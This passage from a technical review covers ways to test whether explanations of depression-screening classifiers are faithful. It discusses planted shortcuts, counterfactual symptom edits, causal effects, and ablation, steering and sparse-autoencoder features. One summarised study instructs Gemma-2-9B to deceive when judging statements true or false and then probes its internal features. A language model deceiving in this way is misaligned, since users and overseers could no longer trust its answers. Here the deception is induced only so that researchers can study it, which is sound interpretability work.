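In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They confirmed that a model used the shortcut by adding it to new images and checking that the model's prediction switched to that class for more than 85% of them. This follows the same logic as the prompt swap, and it gives the experiment a known right answer.

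When the tag was in the image, heatmaps of the models that used it highlighted it, but heatmaps of normal models often did too, and no method reliably revealed the blur. In a study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a heatmap, even among people who had been warned about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and a method that tests whether the model uses a concept someone has named in advance.

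*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task. The score can show that an explanation contains traces of a shortcut, but a person still has to notice them.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words as shortcuts in text classifiers, which is the closest experiment to a test on interview transcripts. Some of the most popular attribution methods ranked even simple shortcuts poorly, while a method previously dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for one type of model. A developer could plant a word the same way in a copy of the depression training data and check whether the chosen heatmap highlights it.

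Newer work shows that this check needs a control. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The network trained on the first version used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the image explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly they highlighted it, while its link to the label in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector produced similar pictures.

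The numbers may not carry over to transcripts, because words don't have edges. But the same problem could arise if a method tends to highlight rare or emotional words regardless of what the classifier has learned. Someone who sees "therapy" in red should ask whether it would also be red for a classifier trained on data in which therapy was unrelated to the label.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also make errors when the shortcut is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training pictures of sheep, then examined a test image without the patch that the model got wrong. An ordinary heatmap couldn't show the problem because there was no patch to highlight, but tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images revealed the patch. In DAIC-WOZ, a depressed participant who has never seen a doctor about it may get a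 low score because Ellie never asks "how long ago were you diagnosed". A heatmap can't highlight that question because it isn't in the transcript.

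## Changing what the patient says and measuring the effect

Researchers can rewrite an interview so that a patient with insomnia sleeps well, then run the classifier again. The change in the output is the effect of the concept "insomnia", which they can compare with insomnia's importance in an explanation.

### Direct and total effects

In an invented transcript, a participant lies awake most nights, is worn out all day and feels hopeless. The classifier flags anyone who scores above 0.50.

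| Version of the transcript | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.71 | |
| insomnia removed, fatigue kept | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| insomnia removed, fatigue allowed to fade | 0.48 | −0.23 |

If the participant sleeps well but is as tired as before, the output falls by 0.08. This is the *direct effect* of insomnia. If the participant sleeps well and therefore complains less of tiredness, the output falls by 0.23. This is the *total effect*, which includes insomnia's effect on the output through fatigue.

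Both numbers are correct. A clinician needs the direct effect to know whether the classifier reacts to talk about sleep, and the total effect to know whether it would still flag this person if they slept well. In this case, the two edits lead to opposite decisions.

An editor who removes insomnia from a transcript must also decide what the participant says about fatigue, if anything. If symptoms didn't affect one another, the direct and total effects would be the same. Symptoms of depression tend to occur together, but that alone isn't enough to determine how much the fatigue should lessen. If an underactive thyroid is causing it, better sleep may leave it unchanged. The editor needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to the concepts it influences. The direction of the arrows matters because, if insomnia causes fatigue but not the reverse, removing the fatigue leaves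 the insomnia in place.

The correction for gender bias by Hu and colleagues uses the same split: the part it subtracts is the direct effect of gender.

In symbols, let f(x) be the classifier's output for transcript x, and let concept C change from c to c′. Then:

individual causal concept effect = f(x with C changed to c′) − f(x)

average causal concept effect = average over people of [ f(x with C = c′) − f(x with C = c) ]

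Strictly, the individual effect is an average over everything the same person might have said, since a person can say they sleep well in many ways. In practice, researchers usually have one rewritten text per change.

People who have insomnia also differ from people who don't in hopelessness, appetite and much else, so the difference between the two groups' scores mixes the effects of many symptoms and is not the average effect of insomnia. The average effect can also be small when individual effects are large. If removing insomnia lowers half the scores by 0.2 and raises the other half by 0.2, the average effect is zero.

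### CEBaB and its restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of this kind for text classifiers. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. For example, an editor might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and leave a complaint about a rude waiter as it was. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the one the editor intended.

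Running a classifier on these pairs measures how much each change affects its prediction. For BERT, an early transformer, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, and changing the service raised it by 1.42. When people rated the same reviews, the differences were 1.84 and 0.98. An explanation of BERT that gave service an effect of 0.98 would therefore be wrong, even though it matched the human ratings.

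Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better food, the baseline finds another review with good food whose other labels match, and subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the matching one. None of the six methods clearly beat the baseline, and most did worse.

The choice between direct and total effects hardly matters in these reviews, because better service doesn't change how the food tastes and the editors were told to hold everything else constant.

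### How LIBERTy generates its test cases

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which concepts influence one another. The test starts from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text.

They did this for three tasks: predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, rating job applicants' personal statements, and detecting a disease from a medical forum post. Disease detection is the closest to depression screening. The equations pick migraine, sinusitis or influenza, then set seven symptoms to absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). For a person with migraine, the equation for headache is:

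headache = 0.7 + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × nasal congestion + noise, rounded to 0, 1 or 2

Suppose that this person has strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise value of 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a strong headache. Removing the light sensitivity subtracts 0.6, which leaves 1.0, a mild headache. Light sensitivity relates to headache here much as insomnia relates to fatigue in the invented transcript.

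Toker and colleagues make each pair of posts as follows:

1. Compute the symptoms and record the noise.
2. Pick a persona, which consists of facts about someone's job, hobby and family or friends, and a template based on the structure of a real Reddit post.
3. Have GPT-4o write the post with its random word choice switched off.
4. Change one symptom, keep the noise, and recompute any symptoms that depend on it.
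5. Have GPT-4o write the post again with the same persona and template.

The persona and template represent everything about the writer that should stay the same. Because the equations update the other symptoms when one symptom is changed, the change in a classifier's output measures that symptom's total effect, including its effect through the other symptoms.

The rewritten post can still hint at the symptom it was meant to remove. In one published pair, the change is meant to remove a psychiatric technician's slight weakness. The new post drops her remark about being more tired than usual, but adds that she struggles to keep up with her niece and nephew's "youthful energy". Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so they count such rewording as part of the effect. The new sentence might still affect a classifier's prediction. When human annotators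 were asked whether the same person could have written both posts, they gave the disease pairs an average of 4.62 out of 5.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

The *error distance* is how far an explanation's estimate is from the measured effect, so 0 is perfect. Toker and colleagues average three versions of it, which differ in how much weight they give to the direction and the size of an effect.

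Many explanations give scores on an arbitrary scale, which makes error distance a harsh test. *Order-faithfulness* looks only at the ranking. For concept changes 1 and 2, let E₁ and E₂ be the measured effects and M₁ and M₂ the explanation's scores. Then:

order-faithfulness = share of pairs for which E₁ − E₂ and M₁ − M₂ have the same sign

If a classifier has several outputs, such as three diseases, the comparison covers each of them. The result for the invented participant depends on which effect one measures:

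| Symptom removed | Direct effect | Total effect | Explanation's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| insomnia | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| hopelessness | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| poor appetite | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The explanation ranks hopelessness first, insomnia second and appetite last. All three pairs are in the same order as their direct effects, so its order-faithfulness is 1. Insomnia has a larger total effect than hopelessness, so only two of the three pairs match the total effects, and the score is 0.67. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which effect they measured.

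### The results for disease detection

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 had been trained for the task, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were given only instructions.

Five of the methods use matching, like the baseline in CEBaB. To estimate the effect of removing weakness, they find the three most similar posts by people without weakness and compare the model's outputs for those posts with its output for the original. They differ in how they define similarity. The most successful one uses an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, which Toker and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict the disease. Another method has a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the original post. Concept erasure removes information about a symptom from the model's internal representation. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, applies Shapley values to concepts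 and only gives a ranking for the whole dataset. The results of the other seven for individual posts were:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with the fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on predicted symptom probabilities | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted symptoms themselves | 0.48 | 0.69 |
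| Matching with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Concept erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The difference between the bottom two rows is smaller than it appears, because concept erasure was run on only the three trained models. On those three models, the language model's counterfactuals averaged 0.59 and 0.47, about the same as concept erasure.

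The winning method also had an advantage, because its encoder and one of the models it had to explain are both DeBERTa networks trained to predict the disease. It scored 0.18 and 0.86 on that model. Without that model, its averages are about 0.40 and 0.73, which are still better than any other method's.

An order-faithfulness of 0.36 is strangely low, since guessing should get about half the pairs right. The language model's counterfactuals scored only 0.10 for Llama-3.1. Ties may explain these low scores. If neither of two edits changes the output, the explanation scores them equally, which probably counts as an error whenever the measured effects differ.

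Across all three datasets, Toker and colleagues also ranked concepts by their average importance. Order-faithfulness on this global test was 0.41 for ConceptSHAP and 0.85 for matching with the fine-tuned encoder. ConceptSHAP may do badly partly because it measures how much a concept contributes to the model's predictive performance, not how much it changes the model's output. A clinician should expect worse results for individual patients than these global ones, because individual errors can cancel out in an average. For a single post about a disease, even the best method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order.

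The models reacted differently to the same changes. Changing the weakness symptom produced absolute changes in the three diseases' probabilities that summed to an average of 0.51 for Qwen-2.5 and only 0.22 for GPT-4o. A symptom ranking measured on one classifier therefore can't replace testing another.

### Why generated counterfactuals did well on CEBaB and badly on LIBERTy

Gat and others had found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favoured these counterfactuals because its reference texts are also edits. People and language models both tend to change a few words of a short review and leave the rest alone. The reference posts in LIBERTy instead follow the equations, which Gemini was not given, so it had to guess what else should change.

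Running a classifier on a human-edited review measures the effect of that edit exactly. LIBERTy is therefore too harsh in saying that tests against human edits measure how well a model imitates human editing and do not assess causal effects. If someone removes light sensitivity but leaves the headache strong, the result is close to a direct effect. LIBERTy counts this as an error because it uses the total effect as its reference.

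The difference between direct and total effects can't be the whole explanation either. In the disease equations, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, so for the other five, the direct and total effects of removing the symptom are the same. Yet Gemini's counterfactuals did worse on disease detection than on the other two datasets, where the concepts influence one another much more.

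Wording may matter more. GPT-4o writes each reference post from scratch, whereas Gemini edits the post it receives, so traces of a symptom can disappear or move throughout the text in GPT-4o's version. Small edits that rarely change the classifier's output would also produce many ties. Matching compares the original with other posts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, so its texts resemble the reference posts in style.

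The prompt probably made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications and chose the one that named the concepts that could change and those that had to stay fixed. They call it the best, but in their results a prompt that listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error distance (0.54 compared with 0.57).

The ranking of methods may not apply elsewhere, because all the texts are synthetic, the posts concern migraine, sinusitis and influenza, and Toker and colleagues chose the causal graph. They reply that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model, so the graph need not be true of real patients. This is a good defence of LIBERTy for comparing explanation methods. But a different graph would give different total effects, and posts that state each symptom plainly are much easier to match than a rambling interview.

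### The nearest tests on depression and suicide-risk models

Nobody appears to have published a test that edits symptoms in depression interviews, measures how a classifier's output changes, and scores explanations against that change, though several studies do part of this.

*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edited the evidence for symptoms in depression dialogues. In some versions the speaker denies the symptom, attributes it to someone else, or takes back or contradicts an earlier remark. The study tested judge models, which classify whether a dialogue contains enough evidence about a symptom. The results show whether a judge detects the edit, but not whether a depression classifier used the symptom.

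*From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on BehavDep, a classifier that scores recordings for behaviours such as slow speech and low eye contact, then predicts depression from those scores. Editing the score for slow speech barely changed the system's performance and left the example labelled depressed. Editing the scores for flat facial affect and reduced facial movement together switched the label to normal. This pattern fits a classifier with redundant evidence, like the "either" classifier. But the edits changed scores inside the system rather than the patient's behaviour. BehavDep computes its "slow speech" score by comparing its internal features with the meaning of that phrase, so the score might not reflect how slowly someone speaks.

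*Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (2025) edits scores on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression symptoms, to find sets of changes that would make a model recommend a different class of antidepressant. In one example, it holds psychic anxiety fixed because that symptom is unlikely to change quickly. Finding such sets is a different task from measuring the effect of one named symptom. The paper says the edits reveal a causal relationship between symptom severity and medication, but that relationship is inside the model and may not reflect good prescribing.

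*Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (2026) describes a system for predicting suicide risk that generates alternative reactions a user might have had to an online conversation. The system uses these reactions to make its prediction, not to check an explanation of it.

### A design for depression interviews

A test could begin with the eight PHQ-8 problems, plus anything else the classifier might use, such as a past diagnosis. People who have read only the transcripts need to label which of these each participant talks about. The symptom summaries in *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) are unsuitable as labels because the three trained annotators who summarised the DAIC-WOZ transcripts also saw each participant's PHQ-8 answers. A summary could therefore include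 a symptom that never came up in the interview.

Clinicians would draw the causal graph before anyone runs the classifier. If they disagree, for example about whether poor sleep causes poor concentration, the testers can measure the total effect under each graph and report both results.

For each symptom, a writer would produce several versions of the interview:

| Version | Sleep | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
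| original | lies awake most nights | worn out all day |
| reworded | the same, in other words | the same, in other words |
| silent | not mentioned | unchanged |
| denied, direct effect | sleeps well | unchanged |
| denied, total effect | sleeps well | a little tired after work |

The reworded version is the control. If new wording alone changes the output by 0.07, a direct effect of −0.08 is weak evidence that the classifier uses insomnia. An interview in which the patient says "I sleep fine" and one in which nobody mentions sleep need to be separate versions, because a classifier may treat them very differently. Having two or three people write each change would show how much the result depends on one person's phrasing.

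If the participant now sleeps well, Ellie's follow-up question about the sleeping problem makes no sense, but removing it could also remove a shortcut the classifier may use. The testers could run the direct-effect version once with her original question and once with a neutral one, and report the difference separately. The test also suits only text classifiers. Testing a classifier that uses the voice would require a new recording, since the old one still contains the original answer.

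#### Who checks the edits

Two clinicians who didn't write the edits should check each version independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They shouldn't know which version is the original or what the classifier predicted for it. They would label every symptom in the text and judge whether the same person could plausibly have said all of it. The testers would keep an edit only if the intended symptom had changed and the others had stayed the same or changed as the graph requires.

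Using a language model as the checker would be cheaper, but in Xu and colleagues' study, individual model judges recovered the intended state of the edited dialogues only 4% to 28% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for people. When the edit inserted a denial, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the expected answer in 10 of 16 valid judgments and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 5. Some early failures came from faulty prompts and provider errors, and stronger models may do better. Before using a model judge, a tester would have to compare it with clinicians on a sample of these edits.

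#### What can go wrong

Automatic edits to clinical cases often fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to make a small, realistic change to the case so that a different answer became correct, then answer the new version. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. One good edit doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. A bad one changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, which had no bearing on the answer.

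Of the 672 failures, 57.3% left the answer unchanged, 26.0% changed too much of the case, and 15.5% restated the new answer instead of changing the clinical facts. The rest were formatting errors. An edit would also spoil a test of a depression classifier if it changed too much or simply stated the answer, such as by having the participant say they aren't depressed.

When testing a depression classifier, however, an unchanged score must not count as a failed edit. If a valid edit removes insomnia and the score stays at 0.71, the insomnia was not necessary for that score. Testers who discarded such edits would keep only the cases in which removing insomnia changed the score, and would greatly overestimate its average effect. The clinicians should therefore accept or reject every edit before the classifier runs.

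A separate part of the study shows that templates can produce incoherent cases. To test for demographic bias, the software added a description of a 45-year-old patient to the start of each case that didn't already open with one in the expected form. One case ended up describing a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Any change in the answer could have come from this contradiction rather than the patient's demographics. The automatic judge didn't label any of the 900 counterfactual edits implausible, which is hard to believe. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, made most of those judgments, and no clinician checked them.

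#### Scoring the explanations, and finding enough interviews

Once the clinicians have approved the edits, the testers run the unchanged classifier on every version and calculate the effects. To compare a heatmap with these effects, they would add up its scores for the words that express insomnia. If the heatmap is faithful, a total of +0.08 would mean that removing insomnia lowers the output by 0.08. The testers can calculate error distance and order-faithfulness for each patient, and should report both separately for direct and total effects.

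Finding enough material may be the hardest part. Xu and colleagues checked 271 E-DAIC interviews for evidence about eight symptoms, which makes 2,168 pairs of participant and symptom. Only 1.9% of these pairs, about 41, had sufficient evidence, which would leave on average about five clear cases of each symptom to remove. The estimate comes from language-model judges and reformatted transcripts, and many more interviews contain partial evidence that a writer could edit. Still, a test on E-DAIC would probably have to add symptoms as well as remove them, and adding and removing can have different effects, as they do in the "either" classifier.

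PDCH, a collection of Chinese psychiatric interviews, looks more promising. By the same standard, 74.1% of its 576 combinations, or about 427, had sufficient evidence. However, the interviews cover only 72 patients, and a result for a Chinese-language classifier would not show what an English one uses.

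## Changing the model's internal representations

Editing a symptom in a transcript also changes the phrasing. A tester with access to the network's internals can leave the transcript unchanged and alter how the network represents it. Most such experiments concern sentiment, factual statements or simple word puzzles, not depression.

### Activations and directions

After each layer of a transformer, every token (a word or part of one) has a list of numbers, its *activations*. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to a *direction* in the space of these numbers, so that text expressing more of the concept lies further along it. A common way to find a direction for insomnia is:

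1. Collect passages that mention insomnia and similar passages that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group.
4. Subtract the average without insomnia from the average with it, and rescale the result to length 1.

Let h be the activations for a new transcript and v the direction. Then:

projection = h · v

ablated activations = h − (h · v) v

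steered activations = h + αv

The projection onto this direction estimates how much insomnia the transcript expresses. Ablation sets the projection to zero, while steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction. After either change, the model runs its remaining layers, and the tester records the new output.

For example, if a layer has only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6).

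### What a layer contains and what the model uses

Suppose that two classifiers share this layer and differ only in their last step:

| Last step | Score before ablation | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × first number − 0.6 × second number | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 × first number | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Anyone inspecting the layer would find the same amount of insomnia in both classifiers, but only the one whose score fell was using it.

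Researchers usually look for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to assign random labels to word types and check whether the probe learns those just as well. Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and later parts of the network may not use it.

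*Concept erasure* turns a probe into a test of use. The tester trains a probe for insomnia, removes the direction it found, and trains another probe on what remains. After repeating this until no probe does better than chance, the tester measures how the model's output has changed. The erasure has to be thorough, and it also has to spare everything else, which is difficult when insomnia and fatigue share directions. (As an explanation method for disease detection, concept erasure had an order-faithfulness of only 0.46.)

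### Symptom vectors in Gemma-3-27B

The closest work on depression is *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). Psychiatrists sorted 51 excerpts from six clinical instruments, including DSM-5 and the PHQ-9, into mood (19), bodily symptoms (24) and suicidality (8). The model's activations separated the three groups best at layer 21, according to three of the distance measures the researchers tried. They averaged each group's activations at that layer to get its symptom vector.

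They then took 423 new passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit, and worked out how much of each vector was needed to reproduce each passage's activations. The median scores were:

| New passages about | Mood score | Somatic score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood | −0.08 | +0.22 | +0.85 |
| somatic symptoms | −0.64 | +0.74 | +0.91 |
| suicidality | −0.74 | +0.34 | +1.40 |

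In each column, the matching group has the highest median, which Zhu and colleagues count as agreement with the clinicians' labels. But a clinician with one patient would read across a row to compare that patient's scores on different symptoms. In every row, the typical passage scores highest on suicidality. The typical mood passage scores −0.08 on mood and +0.85 on suicidality, and even the somatic passages score higher on suicidality than on somatic symptoms.

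The medians in each row add up to about 1, which suggests a reason. Zhu and colleagues built each vector by averaging activations without subtracting a baseline, so all three share a component that any English text produces at layer 21. The scores must add up to roughly 1 to reproduce that component, so when a passage scores low on mood and somatic symptoms, its suicidality score has to make up the rest.

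The vectors are almost parallel. Their condition number, which measures how much small changes in the activations can be magnified in the scores, is 14,612. Zhu and colleagues use a pseudoinverse to deal with this, but they note that it equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. It may therefore not make the scores much steadier.

The mix of sources could also have helped produce the expected pattern in the columns. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, while 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit. A language model had rewritten everything in the third person, because a pilot had found that one instrument's bullet-point format set it apart from the others. It is hard to know whether the rewriting removed the difference between a literary memoir and a Reddit post.

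Zhu and colleagues also made a single depression vector by subtracting the average for nine cheerful excerpts from the average of the three symptom vectors. It separated the 423 depression passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.789. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". They warn that the score does not reliably classify single excerpts. A comparison with happy moments also can't show whether the vector responds to depression specifically or to anything unpleasant.

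All of these results come from reading the model's internal representations. Zhu and colleagues report no ablation or steering, and Gemma wasn't classifying anyone, so there was no decision for the symptom vectors to explain.

### How to test whether a classifier uses a symptom direction

Someone could build a depression classifier on Gemma and test it as follows:

1. Record the classifier's output for a set of interviews.
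2. Subtract the average activation for the other symptoms from the average for somatic symptoms. (Ablating the original somatic vector would also remove what it shares with all text, and would probably wreck the model.)
3. Ablate this direction at layer 21 and record the change in each output.
4. Ablate many random directions, adjusting the strength so that the activations change by the same amount.
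5. Ablate a direction for general negative sentiment.
6. Steer interviews without somatic complaints along the somatic direction, and check whether the output rises.

The random directions show how much an arbitrary change to the layer moves the output. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 50 such controls per model for its emotion directions. It cautions that changes of the same size can still have different effects later in the model.

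Later layers may also rebuild what the tester removed. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent harm to themselves, checks for this by remeasuring the projection onto the removed direction at every layer. Its main ablation method changes the model's weights so that no layer can write along that direction.

The sentiment control matters because *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that depression and sentiment overlap inside all five language models it studied, more than either overlaps with political leaning. Removing one therefore removes part of the other. If ablating "somatic symptoms" and ablating "negative sentiment" lower the classifier's score equally, the classifier may only be responding to a negative tone.

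If adding a direction to the model's activations (steering) raises the classifier's score, the classifier can respond to that direction, but the amount added may be far more than any patient's words produce. Removing the direction while the model processes a patient's words (ablation) shows whether that patient's score depended on it.

Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, steered a language model on a depression task, using the difference between correct and wrong answers rather than a direction for a symptom. The model judged whether Reddit posts were relevant to each of the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory. For each item, the researchers averaged the middle layer's activations for posts followed by the correct answer, subtracted the average for posts followed by the wrong answer, and added a multiple of the difference to the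 model's activations when it judged new posts. This improved both its judgments and its answers when it filled in the questionnaire from a person's posts.

However, the direction for the sadness item runs from wrong answers to right ones, not from cheerful posts to sad ones. Irrelevant posts outnumber relevant ones by almost eight to one in the dataset, so unless the training examples were balanced, the direction would partly represent "answer 0 instead of 1". The result is useful for making a small model more accurate, but it doesn't establish that the model uses sadness.

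### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far require someone to name the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidates by itself. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a long list of features z, almost all of them zero for any given text, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

reconstructed h = W₂z + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero, and the W and b terms are numbers learned in training. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. To find out what a feature stands for, people read the texts that activate it most strongly. To find out whether a classifier uses it:

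1. Replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction and record the output.
2. Set one feature to zero, reconstruct again and record the new output.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Comparing with the reconstruction, and not with the original activations, keeps the autoencoder's own errors out of the measured effect.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, distinguish two averages of this effect. Suppose a feature for early waking is active in 2% of transcripts, and ablating it changes the decision in half of those. The average effect is 1% over everyone, which looks negligible, but 50% among the people who mention early waking, and their clinicians need the second figure.

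Studies of mental health models have mostly found features without changing them. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Interpreting Topic Representation in Suicide Ideation Detection Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on two versions of a classifier that detects suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They measured the distance between the average features of posts on a topic and those of unrelated posts. In the version trained partly on posts written by ChatGPT, the distance was 0.82 for unemployment and 0.20 for hopelessness. They say that separation does not establish causal importance, so these figures don't show that unemployment matters four times as much to the classifier as hopelessness. They suggest changing the features in future work.

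Most topics were further from the unrelated posts in that version than in one trained only on real posts. But ChatGPT wrote the topic posts in the test and people wrote the unrelated ones, so the classifier may only have become better at representing that difference.

The earlier study *pSAE-chiatry* did include an intervention. It found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness in Gemma-2-2B, and strengthening one of the suicide features changed the model's replies. But a feature that changes the text a model generates might not affect a screening score.

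In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the features that can be read from a model and the features it uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive when judging factual statements true or false. A probe on layer 20 could detect whether a statement was true, with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

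Then they ablated 16 features at a time:

| Features ablated | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% |
| random | 0.8% |

The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it. Removing the features that best matched the probe had a modest effect on the answers, even though it disturbed the activations more than removing the shared features did. Ablating the probe's whole direction changed only 18.1% of answers. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed 17.6%, much more than removing those chosen for alignment alone, so a probe can still be a good starting point for finding features that affect the answers. The experiment covers one layer of one model.

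### SHAP scores compared with effects inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution scores against interventions on sparse autoencoder features. The task was the sentiment of film reviews, and the model was GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their procedure was:

1. Convert GPT-2's activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features.
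2. Train a probe to predict a review's sentiment from the features.
3. Use SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.
4. Increase one feature inside GPT-2 and measure how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.
5. Compare the scores with the measured changes for 116 features.

When the probe was a small neural network, correlations between the three attribution methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was 0.28 with this probe and 0.26 with a linear one. Its correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.16 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed reasonably conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

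However, SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment measured effects on GPT-2's choice of words, so the results don't test SHAP alone. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know what affects the language model. But GPT-2 doesn't use the probe when it generates text, and its handling of sentiment may depend on other features. A low correlation could therefore mean that SHAP described the probe badly, or that it described the probe well but the probe doesn't reflect how GPT-2 handles sentiment.

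SHAP described the linear probe correctly, since its scores match the effects of resetting features in any linear model. Agreement can be much higher when the estimated and measured effects are on the same output. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), a gradient-based estimate of the effects of 303 feature ablations in another small language model, Pythia-410M, correlated at 0.987 with the size of the measured effects on that model's output. The estimation method and model were also different, so the use of two targets may not explain the whole gap.

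Averaging also makes the signs of the linear probe's SHAP scores mostly random. A feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so that difference is mostly due to chance. A directional correlation near zero is therefore expected, however good SHAP is on individual sentences. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

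Scores for individual sentences are also closer to what a clinician would see. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP correlated weakly with the size of ablation effects (0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one) and with their direction (0.14 and 0.09). However, these correlations too compare a probe with GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random ones with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance, although GPT-2's word preference moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A depression classifier might give someone a low score because they never mention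 their mood, and the attribution scores might not show this.

### Activation patching

Ablation replaces part of the network's state with nothing. *Activation patching* replaces it with the state from another run, which makes it a natural partner for edited interviews. In the invented transcript with an output of 0.71, changing insomnia to good sleep and keeping the fatigue gave 0.63. To find where in the network that difference arises:

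1. Run the classifier on the edited transcript and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original transcript, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Record the output.
4. Repeat for every other component.

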